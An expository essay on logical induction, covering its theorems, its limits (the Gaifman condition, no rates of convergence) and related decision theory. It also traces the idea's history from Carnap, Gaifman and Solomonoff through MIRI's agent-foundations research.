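Calibration is also easy to fake. Someone who assigns probability 0.80 to each of eight obvious truths and two obvious falsehoods is perfectly calibrated. A logical inductor cannot do this forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for any group of sentences that an efficient trader could pick out, including the obvious falsehoods alone. If a trader can learn each answer before the next prediction, the average error on those predictions shrinks to 0 even when the share of true sentences never settles.

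### Possibilities that stay open

Suppose the process never refutes a sentence, but its price falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. The trader spends at most 1 in total and collects an unlimited number of shares. Every day there is a plausible world in which all those shares pay out, so the trader exploits the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of a sentence settles at 0 only if PA refutes it and, by the same argument with selling, at 1 only if PA proves it.

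This holds only for the settled price. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one day of bad prices.

Theories with infinitely many axioms need a stronger result. If a reasoner treated the axioms of set theory as independent coin tosses, it would give the first n axioms together probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and the whole theory probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the probability that a logical inductor assigns in the limit to the first n axioms together stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

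A logical inductor can also learn from observations. Let the symbols *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>3</sub>, …, which no axiom mentions, stand for the results of successive observations. The settled prices give every finite pattern of results at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's M gives it.

The reverse is false, because M amounts to running a random program, which has no chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of PA, while the settled prices give such patterns positive probability. This is another reason why numbering the sentences of arithmetic and applying M to them fails. As we condition M on more and more axioms of PA, their joint probability falls to 0, and the conditional probabilities may go wrong.

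Conditional prices work better in a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is needed because early prices can break the rules of probability. On day 17, for example, "A and B" might be priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, a ratio of 12. They prove that the capped prices form a logical inductor for the theory with B added. So we can start with no axioms and reach an inductor for PA by conditioning on one more of its axioms each day.

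### Prices of claims about prices

PA can describe the algorithm that sets the prices, so the market also prices sentences about itself, such as "the price of A on day n is between 0.60 and 0.80" for each n. On day n, the price of this sentence is close to 1 if A's price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin shrinks to 0 as n grows.

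As with the sentence L, traders push the price of "this sentence's price on day n is below 0.80" towards the threshold from both sides. On day n the price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The sentence is also true on roughly 80% of days, in the same sense as in the calibration theorem. The reflection principle of 2013 gave a similar sentence exactly the threshold probability, but it only guaranteed that suitable probabilities exist, whereas logical induction uses a program to calculate them.

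A reasoner who expects to be surer of A tomorrow should already be surer of it today. Traders enforce this in a logical inductor. Suppose A costs 0.60 today, and a bundle of shares that pays A's price on some later day costs 0.90. A trader buys A and sells the bundle, receiving 0.30. On the later day, the trader sells A at the new price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, and keeps the 0.30. Today's price therefore comes to match today's expectation of the later price.

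Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, roughly, that today's price for A, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least 0.95. They have to blur the threshold because A could otherwise be the sentence "my later price is below 0.95", which is certainly false if the later price is above 0.95.

### The law that stays in doubt

Logical induction does not meet demand 13, the Gaifman condition restricted to Π1 sentences, which claim that every number passes some mechanical check. Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approach coherent probabilities over PA that meet this demand. The argument about falling prices shows that the price of a true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove settles at a value below 1, however many instances the deductive process confirms.

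The price of "PA is consistent", for example, might settle at 0.7 or 0.95, but it cannot settle at 1. PA does prove, for each number k, that no proof of a contradiction has k or fewer symbols. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. The remaining doubt concerns a contradiction whose proof has an infinite, non-standard length.

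Similarly, if a program runs forever but PA can't prove that it does, the price of "it stops eventually" settles above 0, while the price on day n of "it stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0. Giving up demand 13 therefore matters very little to someone who only has to plan for a finite time.

This limitation is more serious for someone who wants to know whether a general law is true. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, its probability settles somewhere below 1 however many cases the process confirms, and no theorem guarantees that it settles close to 1. Using a stronger theory leaves the same problem for other sentences. Set theory proves that PA is consistent, so an inductor for set theory assigns this a probability that approaches 1, but its probability for the consistency of set theory settles below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can safely condition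 on any sentence consistent with the inductor's theory, because the inductor never rules it out.

### Guarantees without dates

The result about day 23 also holds for the first billion days. A market that becomes a logical inductor only after that still counts as one from the beginning, so none of these theorems guarantees anything about the price on a particular day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related complaint that the theory gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

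Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to 1. The rest is a weakness, because the construction's guarantee allows an astronomical number of mistakes when the trader that corrects them is far down the list. Better bounds for particular kinds of sentence would make the theory much more informative, and nothing proved so far rules them out.

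Garrabrant and colleagues agree that nobody should run their algorithm. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run but whose idea of weighting many predictors by simplicity and success is now common in machine learning. They suggest testing a practical version on a narrow subject, with simple traders and approximate prices found by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The comparison is a reason to try this, but not evidence that it would work.

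The algorithm also can't concentrate on one question. A person curious about Goldbach's conjecture can look for sentences that would imply or refute it, but the algorithm works through its list of traders in the same order whatever anyone wants to know. So it doesn't answer Savage's question about when more thinking is worth the effort. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that another program could make those choices and consult a logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related.

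### Impossible suppositions and old evidence

If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the mathematician might have said that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. After Andrew Wiles's proof, the strictly logical answer is that everything would follow, including 1 = 2, but the first answer is more useful. A logical inductor may give similar answers before its deductive process reaches the proof, since its prices must still allow for the theorem's being false. Once the process reaches the proof, the price of the theorem's being false goes to 0. No trader can then make unlimited gains from an unreasonable conditional price, because a bet that the theorem and some other claim are both false never pays out.

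This matters for decisions because a deterministic program has to compare its options, and supposing that it takes any option other than the one it will choose means supposing something provably false about its own output.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak success on old evidence. The market keeps finding new patterns in sentences that the deductive process released long ago. Glymour and Garber wanted to know why Einstein's theory deserved credit for explaining an anomaly that astronomers already knew about. In the algorithm, a trader that joins on day 1,000 gets no such credit. Its weight is fixed in advance, whether or not its strategy would have made money on the first 999 days, so it can gain influence only through later bets. The algorithm also finds its "theories" by going through all programs in order, and we learn little from this about how a scientist thinks of a good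 one.

### Is it the right criterion?

An odd consequence of the definition suggests that it may be too strict. We might expect the settled prices to be the best possible prices, so that a market which used them from the first day would be ideal. Apart from the fact that no program can calculate them, they fail the criterion:

1. Use the standard process, which by day n has released the theorems with proofs of at most n characters.
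2. On day n, a trader writes a false equation more than n characters long, such as a long row of 1s added together and set equal to 0. The equation's settled price is 0, so the trader buys n shares for nothing.
3. No sentence released by day n is long enough to contain the equation, so the equation is true in some plausible world. In that world the trader's shares are worth n.
4. The trader never loses anything, and its greatest plausible worth grows without limit. So it exploits the market.

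A market therefore fails the criterion if it becomes completely certain of the truth too far ahead of the proofs. A logical inductor's prices for such equations also fall to 0, but slowly enough that the trader has to pay for its shares.

A looser criterion could permit constant prices of this kind. According to unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, the choice between the two criteria matters less than it seems. If a single method of setting prices meets the looser criterion for every deductive process, using only what the process has released so far, then it also meets the original one, perhaps under some further technical conditions. This suggests that the definition should have required success with every process from the start. A market that succeeds with only one process may do so because its designer knew the answers, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works for all of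 them.

The central idea also had a precedent outside logic. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster sees a gambler's continuous betting rule in advance and announces a probability at which the gambler cannot gain. If the gambler would buy at 0.30 and sell at 0.70, there is a price in between at which he does neither, because the rule is continuous. Logical induction uses the same method to set each day's prices for many sentences at once. What it adds is a link between the prices and a process that slowly releases theorems, and the coherence that follows from that link.

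### From prices to decisions

An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected reward can avoid an action forever because of an unjustified low estimate of its reward. The reason is the same as for impossible suppositions. If the agent never takes the action, no trader profits by correcting the price of "the agent takes it and gets a good reward" relative to the price of "the agent takes it". Garrabrant pointed out this problem in 2017. Occasional random choices would fix it, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

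They start from decisions instead of probabilities. In one of their problems, an agent can take 0.5 for certain, or take an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows every logical fact cannot choose correctly here, because it knows its own choice in advance. If it is going to take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it is going to take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5.

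Their agent faces a long series of problems and, in each one, chooses an option and estimates its reward. It learns only the reward of the option it took. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
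- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis always recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.5. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and after that the agent's estimates are at least 0.5. Since those estimates cannot exceed the agent's rewards on average, the agent must earn 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the certain option almost every time. By similar reasoning, the agent comes to prefer a certain 0.6 to a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, as long as it can't predict the digit better than chance.

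The construction holds an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the agent's choice, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks to 0, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time, so it can always afford to be tested again.

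This approach takes much less computation than logical induction, because the agent needs only slightly more time than its slowest hypotheses, but it gives up coherence between sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could recover this coherence, and conjecture that logical inductors with some randomness could be used to build the kind of agent they describe.

Their theory also applies to games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate even though each aims only at its reward in the current round. They can also learn to defect, since the theorem allows almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone.

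*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still proposes logical induction as an answer to a related problem. FairBot is a program that searches, within a fixed budget, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. With a logical inductor's prices, a program could also act on claims that it rates as likely but cannot prove.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu look for a procedure that takes a question and a list of arguments and returns an estimate, which better arguments can later revise. Without an argument linking two facts, the procedure treats them as independent. For example, a number N near 10<sup>100</sup> is prime with probability about 1/230, and so is N + 2, so the procedure would at first estimate the probability that both are prime at about 1 in 53,000. Adding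 the argument that N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. The procedure would use such an argument as soon as somebody supplied it, whereas a logical inductor would need traders to discover the link through betting. The three list coherence properties that the procedure should have, show that no existing candidate has them all, and leave open whether any procedure could.

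## How much did agent foundations take from the older programme?

Logical induction meets demands that Carnap, Hacking and Savage made decades before anyone at MIRI worked on the subject. This doesn't show where its inventors got those demands, because people who start from the same problem often arrive at the same requirements.

A reference list shows which works the authors knew by the time they published, but they may have found some of them only after finishing their own. A definition or theorem that a proof depends on is better evidence of influence, though the authors may have learned it from a textbook or a colleague. Participants' recollections can show the order in which ideas arose. A work's absence from them is poor evidence that the participants hadn't read it, since somebody writing a short memoir has little reason to list everything they had read.

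### Two priors with different ancestors

Demski cited seven works in 2012. Two are textbooks, one on computability and logic and one on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object. One paper generalises that measure, and two concern programs that invent mathematical conjectures. The last two are Gaifman's 2004 paper on limited resources and a 2003 paper on classical and intuitionistic probability by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The list does not include Carnap, Gaifman's 1964 paper, or Scott and Krauss.

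Demski took the coherence rules from Weatherson and simplified them for classical logic. These rules are equivalent to the older programme's central definition, so Demski used that definition without going back to its original source.

He took the problem of logical omniscience from Gaifman, along with an example. Marin Mersenne believed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 was prime, which a mathematician disproved in 1903. This belief and Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication together implied that 0 = 1.

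Otherwise, Demski relied on algorithmic probability, the field that grew out of Solomonoff's work. He encoded strings of 0s and 1s as logical sentences so that he could compare his prior with mixtures of computer programs. He conjectured that his prior and one such mixture were equivalent in the loose sense that reaching a conclusion with either takes at most a constant multiple of the evidence required with the other. He did not compare his prior with Carnap's functions or Gaifman's measures.

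Hutter and colleagues, by contrast, opened with a quotation from Gaifman, said they were building on his 1964 paper and on Gaifman and Snir, and hoped to draw more attention to the "beautiful ideas" in the latter. Their theorems also depend on that work. The condition they impose on quantified sentences is Gaifman's, under the name Scott and Krauss gave it, and the term "non-dogmatic" comes from Gaifman and Snir. Of the priors published in 2012 and 2013, theirs is the clearest case of direct borrowing from the older programme, but none of the paper's four authors gave MIRI as an affiliation.

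Recent papers gave MIRI's researchers a way to discuss Gaifman's ideas without reading Gaifman. In notes on the December 2013 workshop, Hahn names two people under "past work", Demski and Hutter, and has the placeholder "REF" where each reference should be. The notes are informal, so the placeholders prove little, but they are consistent with a group working from recent papers. By January 2015 the group was looking at older work, and MIRI announced that the survey by Soares and Fallenstein discussed "a number of historical results". Whatever those results were, MIRI's researchers knew of them a year before anyone there thought of the market used in logical induction.

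### Credits of different strengths

Garrabrant and colleagues cite far more sources and describe how these influenced their work. They say that they use Demski's framework and Gaifman's notion of coherence, which they trace back through Łoś. They call the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others a "key inspiration" and Solomonoff's theory a significant one. They consider Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but call their own approach "quite similar to his in spirit".

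Other credits only record who had an idea first. Garrabrant and colleagues trace non-dogmatism to section 53 of Carnap's book, calibration to Pascal, and trust in one's own later reasoning to David Hilbert in 1902. They surely knew without Pascal that events to which a good reasoner gives a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time, and the credit to Carnap is of the same sort. Elsewhere they name Carnap as one of seven people, from Pascal to Edwin Jaynes, behind the Bayesian probability theory that inspired their methods.

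It also looks as if they assembled the list of 17 demands after the main work, since only two of the demands shaped the algorithm. They write that Savage stated demands which their solution "in fact" meets, and that Eells named others which it "manages to satisfy". Authors who had worked from Savage's list would be unlikely to put it that way. They also had about six months to read between the discovery and the publication.

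Garrabrant and colleagues attribute to Gaifman's 1964 paper the requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general law as its instances accumulate. Gaifman stated a rule that determines the probability of a quantified sentence from the probabilities of its instances. Hutter and colleagues turned that rule into a requirement on learning, and Garrabrant and colleagues also cite them for it.

They suggest that the work most closely related to their own is "perhaps" that of Matthias Thimm and others in artificial intelligence on reasoning from inconsistent databases, rather than that of Carnap or Gaifman.

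### What Garrabrant remembers

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* mentions neither Carnap nor Gaifman. It begins in June 2013 with a puzzle about how an agent should merge its probabilities for two facts after discovering that they are logically equivalent. Good and Garber had already written about this kind of discovery, but Garrabrant presents the problem as one that arose independently of their work.

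The solution was a procedure that looks for sets of sentences whose probabilities ought to add up to 1 but don't, and repeatedly adjusts those probabilities. When Garrabrant described it to Demski in December 2013, Demski thought it either wrong or equivalent to his own prior. Garrabrant now says that Demski was right and had the better proposal. The two had separately reached the same question and much the same idea of an answer, a probability distribution over complete theories, but not clearly the same prior. Garrabrant had only conjectured that his procedure converges, and the distribution it was meant to converge to is the worst-case prior in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, a repost that rates that prior well below Demski's.

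Influence is hard to separate from coincidence. For example, Savage's 1967 complaint and the conversation at MIRI that led to the Benford test both used a remote digit of π. Someone in that conversation may have read Savage, or π may simply be an obvious example of a settled fact that nobody knows.

The history shows a clearer debt to machine learning. In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, based on "sleeping experts", forecasters who may decline to predict on some days and whom the learner judges only on the days they do predict. Garrabrant calls this "pretty close" to what happens in logical induction, where a trader who specialises in exploiting one kind of mistake and otherwise stays out of the market is a sleeping expert with money. The continuity requirement came from Taylor, who borrowed it from reflective oracles.

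Garrabrant thought of the market on a walk to work in February 2016. A reader later asked him how much Dutch book theorems had contributed to the idea, and a reply under the post predicted an answer between "very" and "crucially". This was probably someone else's guess, since people don't usually predict their own memories. The credit to Dutch book arguments in the 2016 paper is better evidence, because Garrabrant co-wrote the paper. The history doesn't mention Carnap, but this is weak evidence on its own, because it also leaves out the prediction markets of Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which the 2016 paper discusses at some length.

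### What people thought at the time

Some readers of Less Wrong, the forum where many of these researchers posted, knew Carnap's work. *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* describes a language whose individuals are points in space and time, with predicates such as "is blue" and "is within the volume of an elephant". A footnote reads: "I stole the idea for the language from Carnap." The post argues that a Bayesian must be certain of "this point is blue or it is not" but needs no opinion about Fermat's last theorem, which the language cannot express.

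The author needs some probabilities for this language and suggests the ones with maximum entropy, adding that the choice doesn't matter, which is true for that argument. But with no other information, maximum entropy gives every state description the same weight, and Carnap rejected those weights because a reasoner who starts from them never learns from experience. The post uses Carnap's language but doesn't address the problem he built it to solve.

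A reader replied with an example from Solomonoff's theory. Consider a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and prints the observed data if it finds one. This program counts towards the probability of the data only if the theorem is false, so calculating that probability exactly requires settling the theorem. The author called this the most convincing counterexample so far, but was still unsure whether it gives the theorem itself a probability.

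Others on the forum suspected that they were repeating old work. In 2014 one contributor complained that academics had solved the problem decades earlier, in language too dense for anybody to notice, and pointed to probabilistic programming. The complaint was half right, since many formal languages did combine logic with probability. But a method that gives every theorem probability 1 cannot give probability 1/10 to each possible value of an uncalculated digit of π.

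The most systematic opinions come from 2016, when the foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and asked twelve people to assess its recent papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records their answers. Open Philanthropy used a form to ask outside reviewers whether each paper drew on "the most important and relevant prior work".

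- On a paper about theorem provers that reason about themselves, the reviewer said yes, and noted that one of the authors had done some of that prior work.
- On *Inductive Coherence*, one reviewer left the question blank but wanted a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work of the 1960s on learning a language in the limit. The other thought the paper built on "some prior work" and missed research on proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be.
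- On the paper about predictions with delayed answers, one reviewer found the authors knowledgeable but said they had wrongly described an earlier result as needing bounded delays. The other thought the setting so new that there was little to draw on.

No reviewer mentioned Carnap or Gaifman. Open Philanthropy had set out to recruit computer scientists, so the omission is better evidence about the reviewers' training than about the papers. Gold's work is nevertheless close to the older programme, because he and Putnam both introduced limit-computable guessing in 1965. One of the foundation's advisers guessed that MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty began with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote about decision theory on Less Wrong.

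MIRI's Nate Soares had expected some reviewers to focus on the wrong related work or a lack of applications. In his reply to the reviews, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), he conceded that the notation in the paper on delays was stranger than it needed to be because "we aren't natives to this subfield". He said MIRI worked with logical sentences because it wanted to study reasoners who are unsure what a program will do, and logic already had well-developed tools for writing down claims about programs.

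Soares also described uncertainty about the physical world as logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail, plus uncertainty about where in the universe we are. Carnap, by contrast, took logic as known and asked what observations support, so he had no use for a probability that changes through calculation. Both programmes assign a probability to every sentence, but for different purposes. That difference seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that MIRI's questions came from Carnap, even if its researchers had read him.

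### From Carnap through Solomonoff

Carnap may still have influenced MIRI indirectly, through Solomonoff, who had studied under him. That is only weak evidence that Solomonoff borrowed from Carnap, but their theories have the same form. Both assign a weight to every possibility before any evidence is seen, based only on a notation, and learning consists of discarding the possibilities that the evidence rules out.

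Carnap's c\* gives extra weight to worlds in which most individuals are alike. Solomonoff changed this, and his M gives the extra weight to sequences that a short program can print. c\* gives the first 100 places in the row of alternately lit and dark lamps a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>, and that probability keeps falling as the row grows. If a 50-bit program prints the whole row, M gives it a probability of at least 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, however long it grows, so M soon predicts the next lamp with near certainty.

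This line of descent clearly continues into agent foundations. Demski set out to define a prior "similar in nature" to Solomonoff's. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* starts from the hope that a Solomonoff-style prior over sentences would inherit the good properties of Solomonoff's method. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a Solomonoff-style approach, and Soares described MIRI's method as "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards".

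Through this line, agent foundations inherited Carnap's ambition to derive a prior from a notation, but not his symmetry requirement, because the positions in a sequence are ordered and M treats them differently. Paris, Vencovská and the other pure inductive logicians kept symmetry and developed it for decades. This difference helps to explain why the two groups' papers look so unlike each other.

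### Idea by idea

| Idea | Where it came from | What agent foundations did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Gaifman, after Łoś; Demski got it through Weatherson | Adopted it unchanged as the goal in the limit |
| Gaifman condition | Gaifman, probably through Hutter and colleagues | Adopted it as a goal, then proved that computable methods cannot meet it |
| Non-dogmatism | Carnap, then Gaifman and Snir | Kept the demand and found a new proof |
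| Random theories | Solomonoff's weights and textbook logic | Largely rebuilt |
| Market prices | Dutch book arguments, prediction markets, online learning | Combined them into something new |
| Symmetry | Johnson, de Finetti and Carnap | Did not use it |

Demski's random theories are the hardest case to judge. Adding sentences one by one, and leaving out any that contradict the earlier ones, is a standard way to complete a theory, called the Lindenbaum construction. By the older representation theorem, any coherent assignment amounts to a random choice of complete theory. Demski added a particular way of choosing at random, taken from Solomonoff, in which shorter sentences come up more often.

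A mistake in Soares's comments suggests that researchers in agent foundations did not always have the older logic in mind. Soares wrote that Demski's prior gives Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 0, because it treats the infinitely many induction axioms as independent. But work by Kleene, Craig and Vaught in the 1950s showed that a single sentence can imply all those axioms, and the process that defines the prior may draw such a sentence. In the same month, Garrabrant and colleagues, including Soares, credited Demski with the first formal statement they knew of the requirement that theories like PA get a positive probability.

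Logical induction took the requirement of non-dogmatism from the older programme, but not the method of meeting it. Carnap and Demski met it by assigning positive weights in advance. A logical inductor is not given such weights, and is non-dogmatic because no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Symmetry is absent for a mathematical reason as well as a historical one. It requires that swapping names leave probabilities unchanged, so "7 is prime" and "8 is prime" would need the same probability, but PA proves the first and refutes the second. Carnap's principle suits individuals about which we know nothing except their names, which is not the case for numbers. The nearest thing in logical induction is the treatment of digits of π, where sentences get equal probabilities because no efficient method can pick out the likelier ones.

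### Has philosophy taken up logical induction?

MIRI's researchers did try to reach the people whose problem they had worked on. Garrabrant (2017) presented the theory at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that draws philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists. The new title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, uses the philosophers' name for the problem.

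The philosopher David Corfield had already commented on Yuan's post in September 2016. He had written a chapter on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, and he recalled that the idea had met considerable scepticism in 2003. He had taken the idea from George Pólya, whom Garrabrant and colleagues also cite as one of the first to study how mathematicians judge what is plausible.

Corfield had used it on the problem of old evidence, applying Garber's approach to mathematics. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is 0. You already knew the area of the ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If the chance that the formula is wrong and still agrees is 0.1, your confidence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

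Corfield complained that logical induction does little to explain what gives mathematicians good reason to believe a conjecture, which is often an analogy. Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, long before anyone could justify the step. Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. If a fast program can list two sequences of statements that are usually true or false together, the inductor's probabilities for one sequence come to reflect its probabilities for the other. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians care about can be written as matching lists. Euler's example supports this doubt, since he had only one striking resemblance to go on.

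The work that builds directly on logical induction, such as the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents, has come mostly from people in or near alignment research. A recent paper from the older tradition suggests that few of these ideas have reached it. At the end of *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel say they have not found a way to make probabilities both computable and able to learn "*logically*". They propose looking at "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. They also suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B.

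Logical induction already contains much of this. Its plausible worlds may contradict arithmetic until the deductive process rules them out, so many of them are impossible worlds. Once the process has released A and "A implies B", B is true in every plausible world, even if the process has not yet released B. A program calculates each day's prices. The three authors might still object that the prices become coherent only in the limit and that nobody knows how fast this happens, which is their complaint about limit-computable priors in general.

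Their reference list includes Hacking, Garber and Gaifman but not Garrabrant and colleagues. It also omits Demski's 2012 prior, which is coherent and limit-computable like theirs and already gave every consistent sentence a positive probability. Sawin and Demski's theorem is missing too, although it proves that no limit-computable prior, theirs included, can give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. One paper is a small sample, and it may show only that logical induction circulated mainly as a preprint and on forums that philosophers of probability seldom read. But its authors were looking for this kind of result, so the omissions are stronger evidence than they would be in a general survey.
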